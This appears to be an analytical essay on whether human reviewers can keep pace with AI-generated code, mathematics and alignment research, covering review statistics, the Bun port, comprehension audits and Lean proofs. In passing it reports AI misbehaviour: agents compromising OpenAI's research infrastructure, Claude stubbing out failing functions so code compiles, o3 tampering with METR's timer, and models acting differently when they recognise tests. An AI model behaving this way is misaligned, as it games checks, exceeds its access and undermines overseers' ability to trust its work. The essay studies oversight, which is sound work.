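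These figures give a rough estimate of how long raw agent output takes to read. If the agents in those teams worked six times their users' hours, they worked 240 hours a week. Reading their output took half a working week, or 20 hours, which is at least 8% of the time spent producing it. Careful reading of a finished paper takes at most 0.3% of the time behind it. The comparison mixes a few teams with a company-wide average, and $c$ would be lower if an hour of agent work replaces several hours of human work. Even if it replaced ten, $c$ would be 0.8%. Raw output therefore probably takes much longer to check than papers do, for the amount of work behind it. If those teams' agents produced twice as much, reading it all would fill the whole working week.

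Waiting agents are also some evidence that human attention is scarce. If people had answered at once, the same sessions could have done up to five times as much work. But a waiting agent costs very little money, and people may open more sessions than they need so that one is always ready. The 80% figure would then be a poor measure of how much research the company is losing.

METR, on the other hand, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Both accounts can be right, because a shortage of reviewers slows research only if the company waits for them. Otherwise, work goes unchecked, which a benchmark index doesn't measure.

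OpenAI held back some research in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons, rather than because it had run out of reviewers. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it added more restrictions for Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads it analysed, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Restricting a company's best model to give reviewers time to catch up may therefore barely reduce the total amount of work to check.

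Hiring more reviewers may not be easy either. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The company was growing and reorganising at the same time, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Experienced staff are probably better reviewers, which helps for now. But if other companies hire in the same way, fewer people will get the early practice they need to become experienced.

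## Code review as output grows, and auditing a sample

AI companies publish little about how closely their staff read what AI systems produce, but ordinary software teams leave a much better record of their reviews. A developer submits each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on or approve. Someone then merges the changes into the shared code, and if they cause trouble, a developer can undo them with a revert. Platforms such as GitHub store these steps, so researchers can see what reviewers did as the amount of code grew.

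### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. (This ratio covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

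AI probably caused only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46, and two other methods gave less than 1.2. But reviewers had to handle the extra code whatever its cause. The company also had more developers, so its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

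| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase. Approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks a lot like a fixed capacity for careful review, although someone who approves a change silently may still have read it. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because total volume also grew, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold.

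Review also became slower. After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Much of that time is presumably waiting, so the figure doesn't show how many hours reviewers spent. The slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge before the increase, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell again in 2026, but only because the company sent fewer changes through careful review. It had passed its break-even point and chose to go ahead with unreviewed work.

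### What flat revert rates leave out

Despite this, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) similarly found no robust rise in defect-related activity after open-source projects adopted AI.

These results are good evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious failures. If human review alone had been stopping large numbers of serious bugs, ending it for a fifth of all changes should have had a visible effect. Either human reviewers had been catching few such bugs, or the AI reviewers caught them instead.

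But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and think it worth undoing. They soon notice a crash, but a bug that leaks test data into a model's training raises the model's score, so they have little incentive to undo it. If fewer people read the code, they will find fewer faults of this kind, and the revert rate could even fall. He and colleagues add that reverts miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

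Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of changes contain a hidden fault that never leads to a revert, human reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they review, and AI reviewers catch none. Given how much the company's volume of changes grew and its human review fell, 3.7 times as many hidden faults would get through each month, and the revert rate would not change.

### Comments per line in AI projects

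That company sells customer-support software, whereas Bodkin and colleagues studied AI development itself, using 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. For each merged pull request that someone other than the author had reviewed, they divided the number of comments on particular lines by the number of lines changed. They excluded comments by bots, and they counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request so that a few long discussions wouldn't distort the result.

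In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 (36% of the earlier level) for pull requests with traces of AI use and 1.82 (46%) for those without. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the 17% of pull requests in which Bodkin and colleagues detected AI is a minimum, and some of the "non-AI" code surely came from AI too.

Comments per pull request fell much less than comments per line. According to the study's monthly totals, reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request grew from roughly 370 lines to more than 600, which accounts for most of the fall in comments per line. Total comments doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but the amount of reviewed code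 more than quadrupled.

People are reviewing more than they used to, but the code is growing faster. Part of the growth comes from new projects, but the comment rate fell almost as much in the 332 repositories that were active throughout. Fewer comments per line needn't mean worse review if AI-written code is merely longer, or if automated reviewers now handle the minor points first. The line counts also include software-generated files, which nobody would normally read.

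Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. They call them fleet operators because the accounts use automation to submit many changes. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and only a fifth in June 2026, compared with almost 80% for other non-AI code. Reviewers left 0.8 comments per thousand lines on those they reviewed. But in repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June, so most of the decline happened in newer projects. The accounts qualified by volume alone, and the study doesn't establish how much of their code AI wrote.

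Other studies of open-source software found even less recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though project maintainers may have looked at them without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

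### From lines of code to releases

The amount people have to review depends on the stage at which they check. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. It estimates the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

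| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how well one can replace the other. In Forethought's formula for computing power, this corresponds to $\rho = -3$, a far tighter bottleneck than the −0.2 Forethought uses as an example. If the two inputs had equal weight, even unlimited AI output at one step would raise the output of the next by only 26%.

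Human bottlenecks may be only part of the explanation. Much of the extra code could be padding, or belong to projects that weren't worth releasing. The number of new apps has risen in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of those marketplaces. We can't tell from the data whether the apps are poor or people haven't found them.

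A team that reads every line has 17 times as much to read, while a team that checks only finished releases has 1.3 times as many to check. But if all the new code went into releases, each release would contain about 13 times as many new lines, and the reviewers would have seen none of the intermediate steps.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic's coding tool depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. The job took 11 days in May 2026.

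Assume that a careful reader can inspect 300 lines an hour. This rate is a guess, and it would vary with the difficulty of the code. Reading as many lines as the original had would then take

$$\frac{535{,}496}{300} \approx 1{,}785 \text{ hours}$$

or about 45 working weeks. The Rust version added more than a million lines, which would take at least 83 weeks. To read those lines in the 11 days it took to write them, the company would have needed about 38 people working eight hours a day. A single minute of output at top speed would have kept one reader busy for more than four hours.

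Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to do the translation by hand. If the team had four people, inspecting the new code would take at least 43% as long as writing it, far more than peer review takes for a paper. At that rate, a company whose entire staff only inspected code could keep up with only 2.3 times its unaided output.

Nobody read all of the translated code. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each of which checks that the program does one thing correctly. The tests were in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new one. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read the translation guide that the copies followed, spent most of the 11 days watching their output for problems, and changed their instructions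 when he found any. If he worked ten hours a day, he spent about 1.4% of the time a team of four would have needed.

Some of the problems would have been easy to miss. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The AI reviewers also caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. By the end, the full test suite passed on all six of Bun's target platforms.

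The new version seems to work. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool has used it since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of the tool (Willison, 2026). But passing the tests shows only that the program does what the tests check. Sumner decided to translate Bun because it kept having memory bugs that much the same tests had failed to catch. Rust's compiler rejects many such bugs, though some sections of the translated code still bypass its checks.

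A translation is also unusually easy to test, because the original program defines the right answer. A new training method has no older version to compare it with, and researchers don't know in advance what result a correct experiment would give. The Bun port shows how much less work checking can take when good tests already exist, but for most research somebody would have to devise the tests first.

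### Asking staff to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose another way to check a sample of a laboratory's work, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment, a change to a training method or a new dataset, and test whether the people responsible understand it. The piece may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. The auditors first study the code and records without telling the team, then call the team at short notice to a meeting that lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam.

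The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to explain in depth how each important part works, why the team designed it that way and what process it followed. The team must also be familiar with the results and how it analysed them. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers generally don't know.

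If a team fails, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company would suspend all releases from that part of the organisation and withdraw systems it had already released.

In a fictional example, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team's leader says the software excludes runs that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be promoted. The team fails the audit, even though it reviewed every pull request and all its tests passed.

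The audits test whether people understand the work, so a team can pass even if the work is wrong. In a second fictional example, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first, but he can explain exactly what he did, so his team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share $p$ of a laboratory's work would fail an audit. If the auditors choose at random, each audit has a probability of $1-p$ of finding nothing wrong, and $n$ independent audits all find nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

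$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, because $0.75^{17}$ is a little under 0.01.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would take two full-time auditors about three months. They estimate 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' training or the work of giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit. The table applies this figure to other failure rates, assuming 1,920 working hours in a year.

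| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance | Auditors' time for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 0.4 years |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 1 year |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 2.1 years |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 109 years |

The total amount of research doesn't appear in the formula. A lab that produces 100,000 pieces of work a quarter needs no more audits to find a common problem than one that produces 1,000. Two auditors could therefore detect a general loss of understanding at almost any progress multiplier, as long as the work doesn't become harder for them to follow.

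Finding every rare, serious flaw takes far more audits than finding one. Suppose a laboratory produces 10,000 pieces of work, and ten contain a dangerous flaw that an audit would reveal. Auditors who checked 4,603 pieces would almost certainly find at least one of the ten, but on average they would find fewer than five. To have a 99% chance of finding all ten, they would have to audit 9,990 pieces. If output grew tenfold and the share of flawed work stayed the same, there would be 100 dangerous flaws. To have the same chance of finding them all, auditors would have to check almost all of the 100,000 pieces, so the amount of checking would grow as fast as the research.

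Seventeen audits without a failure don't rule out even common faults. If 16% of the work would fail, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no failures in 17 audits. The auditors also won't recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits rather than 17 to detect a failure rate of 25%.

Auditors could find failures with fewer audits by choosing suspicious work, for example from teams whose output had tripled while their review comments dwindled. If 5% of all work would fail an audit but 25% of the suspicious work would, 17 audits of suspicious work would have about the same chance of finding at least one failure as 90 random audits (99%). Some audits should still be random, because healthy review figures don't prove that people understand their work, and because only random audits allow the laboratory to estimate how often its work as a whole would fail.

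### Objections to the audits

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. If a pilot found no problems, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting misunderstanding. The pilot could at least show whether two auditors agree about the same team. Bodkin and colleagues want the two auditors to grade each team independently and agree at least 90% of the time.

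Teams might cram for the meeting, so they would get little notice. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be reluctant to fail anyone. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer laws that require outside audits and don't let companies choose their own auditors. But few outsiders know enough about frontier AI research to do the job, and there are only a few companies to pay them. Engineers could also be blamed for systems they hadn't been given time to understand. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, but managers may find that rule hard to follow when someone's answers have put their release on hold.

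Some researchers argue that people would not need to understand the work if AI reviewers were reliable enough. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI reviewers to be that reliable, so a company should keep people informed until there is a strong safety case for doing without them.

The largest burden may fall on the staff, outside the audits themselves. Because they can't know which work the auditors will choose, they have to understand all of it. Bodkin and colleagues count this as a benefit, and cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But it takes time. Suppose that understanding a piece of research well enough to defend it takes 5% as long as doing it without AI. A staff of 1,000 who spent a fifth of their time on this could keep up with a progress multiplier of 4. If they did nothing else, they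 could keep up with 20. Above that, some teams would fail their audits however conscientious they were, and the company would have to slow its research or lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could push companies to weaken the audits, and think the best protection is rules that bind every company.

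## Checking finished AI research in mathematics and alignment

A comprehension audit tests whether people understand a piece of research. In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it, which could make checking take far less work. The largest trial of this idea began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. AI agents have also started doing alignment research, which has no equally reliable way to confirm results.

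### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some progress on roughly one in eleven. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

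Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. Before the release, the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group had asked AI developers to publish formal proofs where possible, and it stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

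### What Lean can and can't confirm

Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the theorems already proved. It can check every step of a proof of any practical length.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a smaller release in August, in which OpenAI published ten results with a formal proof for each. Writing a formal proof can be fairly quick. Agents took about 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If the other results were as easy to formalise, OpenAI could presumably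 have covered most of them by November, so some are probably much harder.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and mathematicians conjecture that no odd number is perfect. If the Lean definition also included the number itself in the sum, the only perfect number would be 1, and a few lines would prove that no odd number above 1 is perfect. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid but irrelevant to the conjecture.

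The checker also has to look for unproved assumptions. Authors can add their own axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the rest of the proof can still compile. Software can list both, so finding them takes little time. Reading the definitions takes longer, particularly in fields that don't yet have standard ones.

The human work therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. If AI systems produce longer and harder proofs of theorems that are equally simple to state, the human work needed to check each unit of research, $c$, falls because each result contains more research. Formal mathematics is the clearest case where $c$ could fall as fast as the progress multiplier rises. People would still have more statements to read if AI systems proved more theorems.

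A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the company's most famous results, with the written paper and found that the two didn't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who reads the paper can't rely on the Lean code as evidence that the written argument is correct.

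The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about the theorem itself. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but anyone can check his objection against the published description. If he is right, OpenAI's claim is wrong even if the Lean code has no errors.

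Five physicists had agreed to examine the 1,147-page manuscript before its release, and they kept it private for about a month. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says that their assessments mainly check whether the Lean statements match the claims in ordinary language, which Lean can't do. The month is a poor measure of how long this check took, because it includes waiting and arguments about whether to publish. But the theorem's definitions are so complicated that the check probably took more than a few minutes.

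### Refereeing the rest

If 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remain after three withdrawals have Lean proofs, about 417 don't, and somebody has to read the proofs in those line by line. The true number could be somewhat different because the 42% refers to main results rather than manuscripts.

Surveys of reviewers in all fields suggest that a review takes about six hours, but a difficult proof probably takes longer. In First Proof, a test held in early 2026, mathematicians set ten research-level problems and kept their own answers encrypted while AI systems tried to solve them. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions properly, and that they soon questioned several solutions that had looked credible at first. OpenAI, which entered the test, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert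 review".

The table assumes one referee per manuscript and 1,920 working hours in a year. The three-day figure is one interpretation of "days", and the one-month figure is a guess at how long the hardest papers might take.

| Time per manuscript | All 719 manuscripts | The 417 without Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.2 researcher-years | 1.3 researcher-years |
| 3 working days (24 hours) | 9 researcher-years | 5.2 researcher-years |
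| 1 month (160 hours) | 60 researcher-years | 35 researcher-years |

Even the largest figure is only a quarter of the 240 or so researcher-years that reviewers spent on ICLR alone. Mathematicians together have enough hours to referee the whole release, but each manuscript needs someone who knows its subject, and for many of these problems there may be only a few such people. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists 188 of the papers in *OpenAI Math* (2026), covering theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related areas. Their topics range from matrix multiplication to scheduling jobs on three machines, and an expert on one topic can't easily referee a paper on another.

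Checking also depends on specialists being willing to read the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive and said that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, which would reduce the number of referees if many agreed.

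Referees could save time if they knew how often the model is wrong. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. The list would be most useful if it included proofs that looked convincing but turned out to be false, because these would show referees which kinds of argument deserve the most suspicion.

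A six-hour review of one manuscript already takes twice as long as the three hours of computing behind an average result. This comparison slightly understates the computing needed per result because it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, though those failures don't need refereeing. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses the release to argue that checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one.

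Refereeing time looks much smaller when compared with the time people would need to do the work themselves. If each manuscript represents six months of a mathematician's work, three days of refereeing gives a $c$ of 2.5%, and a month gives 17%. Some of the problems had gone unsolved for decades, so six months may be far too low for them. Even when $c$ is tiny, a field can overwhelm its referees because so much work arrives at once.

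### What mathematicians had found by December

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from the first. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

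The company revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time. Most of the changes repaired proofs or corrected and clarified statements, and one replaced an outdated citation. According to Infobae, some manuscripts needed correcting because errors had invalidated their conclusions. The withdrawn and revised papers make up 2.4% of the release, but that is not an estimate of how many are wrong, because nobody could have read all 722 carefully in a day and some of the revisions were minor.

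Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and that he expected more errors to turn up. This suggests that referees should start with manuscripts that several others depend on, because an error there does the most damage.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. His expectations are informed guesses about papers that few people have studied closely.

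One of the best-known results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, was still unchecked in late November. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Mathematicians may therefore build on a result before anyone has confirmed it, as a company's AI researchers might.

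Famous problems can attract referees much faster. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. 72news.ru, citing the newspaper Vzglyad, reports that researchers had verified the proof by the end of the month. Fame may account for only part of the difference, since proofs also vary in length and in how well their authors explain them. But referees may not give hundreds of less famous results the same attention.

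AI reviewers were of limited help to at least one reader. The ACS article describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model that wrote the manuscripts is presumably more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result might contain a real error, or GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed to follow the proof. A person would have to look for the supposed mistake to know which.

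People also have to judge how important a correct proof is. On 4 December New Scientist reported that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had found that one of OpenAI's proofs established more than the company had asked for. The proof concerned Boolean circuits, a simple model of computation, and settled a harder problem than the one the model had been given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. Lean can confirm that such a theorem is true, but specialists had to recognize why it was important.

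### From proofs to alignment experiments

Few other fields have anything like Lean. Ding and colleagues rank ways of confirming a result by how trustworthy they are. Formal proof comes first, followed by computer-run tests and physical experiments. Human judgement, weak signals and the opinion of an AI model come last.

Experimental evidence is less conclusive than it may seem. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. Automated research systems seldom have a good external check. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that ran a whole research loop by themselves, only one included outside validation of its results in the loop, and it predated language-model agents.

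Alignment research includes work at several of these levels, and some of it produces a score that anyone can recompute. Wen and colleagues (2026), whose work Lermen cites, had agents at Anthropic propose and test ideas for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

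The usual score is the share of the performance gap that the training method recovers:

$$\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

For example, a weak model might answer 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on correct labels might answer 90%. If the strong model reaches 84% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered 24 points of the 30-point gap, for a score of 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that the strong model did as well with the weak model's labels as with correct ones.

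Agents can calculate this score without help, so they can try a great many ideas. The more they try, the more luck inflates the best score. If 1,000 equally good methods are tested with a random error that has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best will seem about 6.5 points better than it really is. With a gap of 30 points, luck alone would add more than 0.2 to its score.

Retesting the winner on new questions removes this illusion and takes very little human time. People also need to check that the agents had no access to the correct answers, which may mean reading the code. As with checking a Lean proof, most of the work is mechanical once someone has set it up properly.

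Deciding whether the experiment represents the real problem is harder. A small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's, so a method that corrects for one kind could fail on the other. Researchers can't settle this from the experiment's scores, so they have to argue about it and test whether the method still works with other kinds of supervisor.

Where there is no agreed score, checking depends entirely on expert judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. These reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had already spent months on the same questions. A laboratory checking new research would have no such reviewers, and to get them it would have to do the research twice, which is a $c$ of 100%.

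### Whether alignment is harder to check

Lermen argues that alignment research is harder to verify than capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems better at tasks. His first reason is that capabilities have clear measures, such as whether a program runs or an answer is right, while properties like honesty or willingness to accept correction are difficult even to define. Researchers also haven't agreed on what an aligned system should do in some situations, such as when two people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

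He adds that a model can't fake high performance but can fake good behaviour. It may behave well when it recognises a test and differently elsewhere. In one study that Lermen cites, a version of Claude mentioned in up to 33% of cases that it was being evaluated. Another study asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, it would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

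A simple calculation shows when this would matter most. Let $p$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and $a$ the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in those tests and otherwise behaves as usual, the rate that researchers measure is

$$p\,(1-a)$$

If Claude Mythos Preview had behaved perfectly in the 29% of transcripts where Anthropic's probes detected test awareness, researchers would still have measured 71% of the true rate of misbehaviour, a tolerable error. At a 90% recognition rate, they would measure only a tenth of the true rate, and at 99% only a hundredth. The error could also be serious at a low recognition rate if the tests the model recognises are the ones designed to reveal the most dangerous behaviour.

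There are good reasons to think that much of alignment can be measured anyway. Weak-to-strong supervision has a score, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, has some benchmarks, including SAEBench, which Lermen mentions. Researchers can even measure the effect of test awareness, which he thinks undermines measurement. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signal of test awareness, misbehaviour increased modestly, which gives some indication of how much the awareness had been hiding.

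Capabilities are also easier to fake than Lermen suggests, as o3's tampering with METR's timer shows, so both kinds of research need someone to check that high scores were earned honestly. Without that check, a company that wrongly believes its new model writes better code will hear complaints from users fairly soon, but one that wrongly believes its model is honest may find out only when the model has an opportunity for deception that no test included.

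The two views are compatible if they describe different parts of the field. Much of the everyday work, such as comparing training methods or building monitors, has measurable results. Deciding whether to trust a very capable system also depends on work whose results are harder to measure. Automating the measurable work would be useful, but a company could mistake fast progress there for progress on the whole problem.

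### How much alignment researchers could check

The results below show what the difference means for review if 600 people work full time on technical alignment research, a round number chosen for illustration. A real count would depend on whether it included students, part-time researchers and engineers who spend only some of their time on safety, and the results would change in proportion to it.

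If all 600 spent a fifth of their time reviewing, they would match 120 full-time reviewers and provide ten researcher-years of checking a month. Without AI, 600 people produce 50 researcher-years of research a month. The table gives their review capacity and the field's break-even multiplier under three assumptions about how much time checking takes.

| Checking cost | Research they could check, researcher-years a month | Break-even multiplier |
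|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.2 |

Checking an experiment with a trustworthy score might take 1% of the time a person would need to do the project, with people inspecting the code and ordering a retest. At 10%, reviewers would have 96 hours to check a project that takes a person six months. They could rerun the code and question the design, but not rebuild most experiments. The last row applies if the only way to judge an argument or an experiment is to redo the thinking.

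A small amount of hard-to-check work can dominate the average. Suppose that 90% of alignment research costs 1% to check and the other 10% costs as much to check as to do. The average is then

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%$$

The field could check about 92 researcher-years a month, which is closer to the second row than the first. So even if most alignment research is measurable, as some people say, reviewers could still fall behind at a multiplier of less than 2.

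These estimates of review capacity are optimistic because many alignment researchers work outside the leading companies and can't review unpublished research unless a company gives them access. Researchers inside may know the work well but depend on the company for their jobs. Reviewers also specialise, as mathematicians do, and an expert in interpretability may be a poor judge of a training method.

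The same calculation supports Lermen's worry that automation will favour capabilities, though he argues for it mainly on the grounds that models are easier to train on tasks with clear scores. Suppose a company waits for human review before it builds on any result and has one reviewer for every five researchers in each field. If checking takes 1% as much work as doing the research in capabilities and 10.9% in alignment, the company could speed up capabilities research 20-fold but alignment research only 1.8-fold. To speed up both equally, it would need about 11 times as many reviewers per researcher in alignment as in capabilities, which is more than two reviewers for each alignment researcher.
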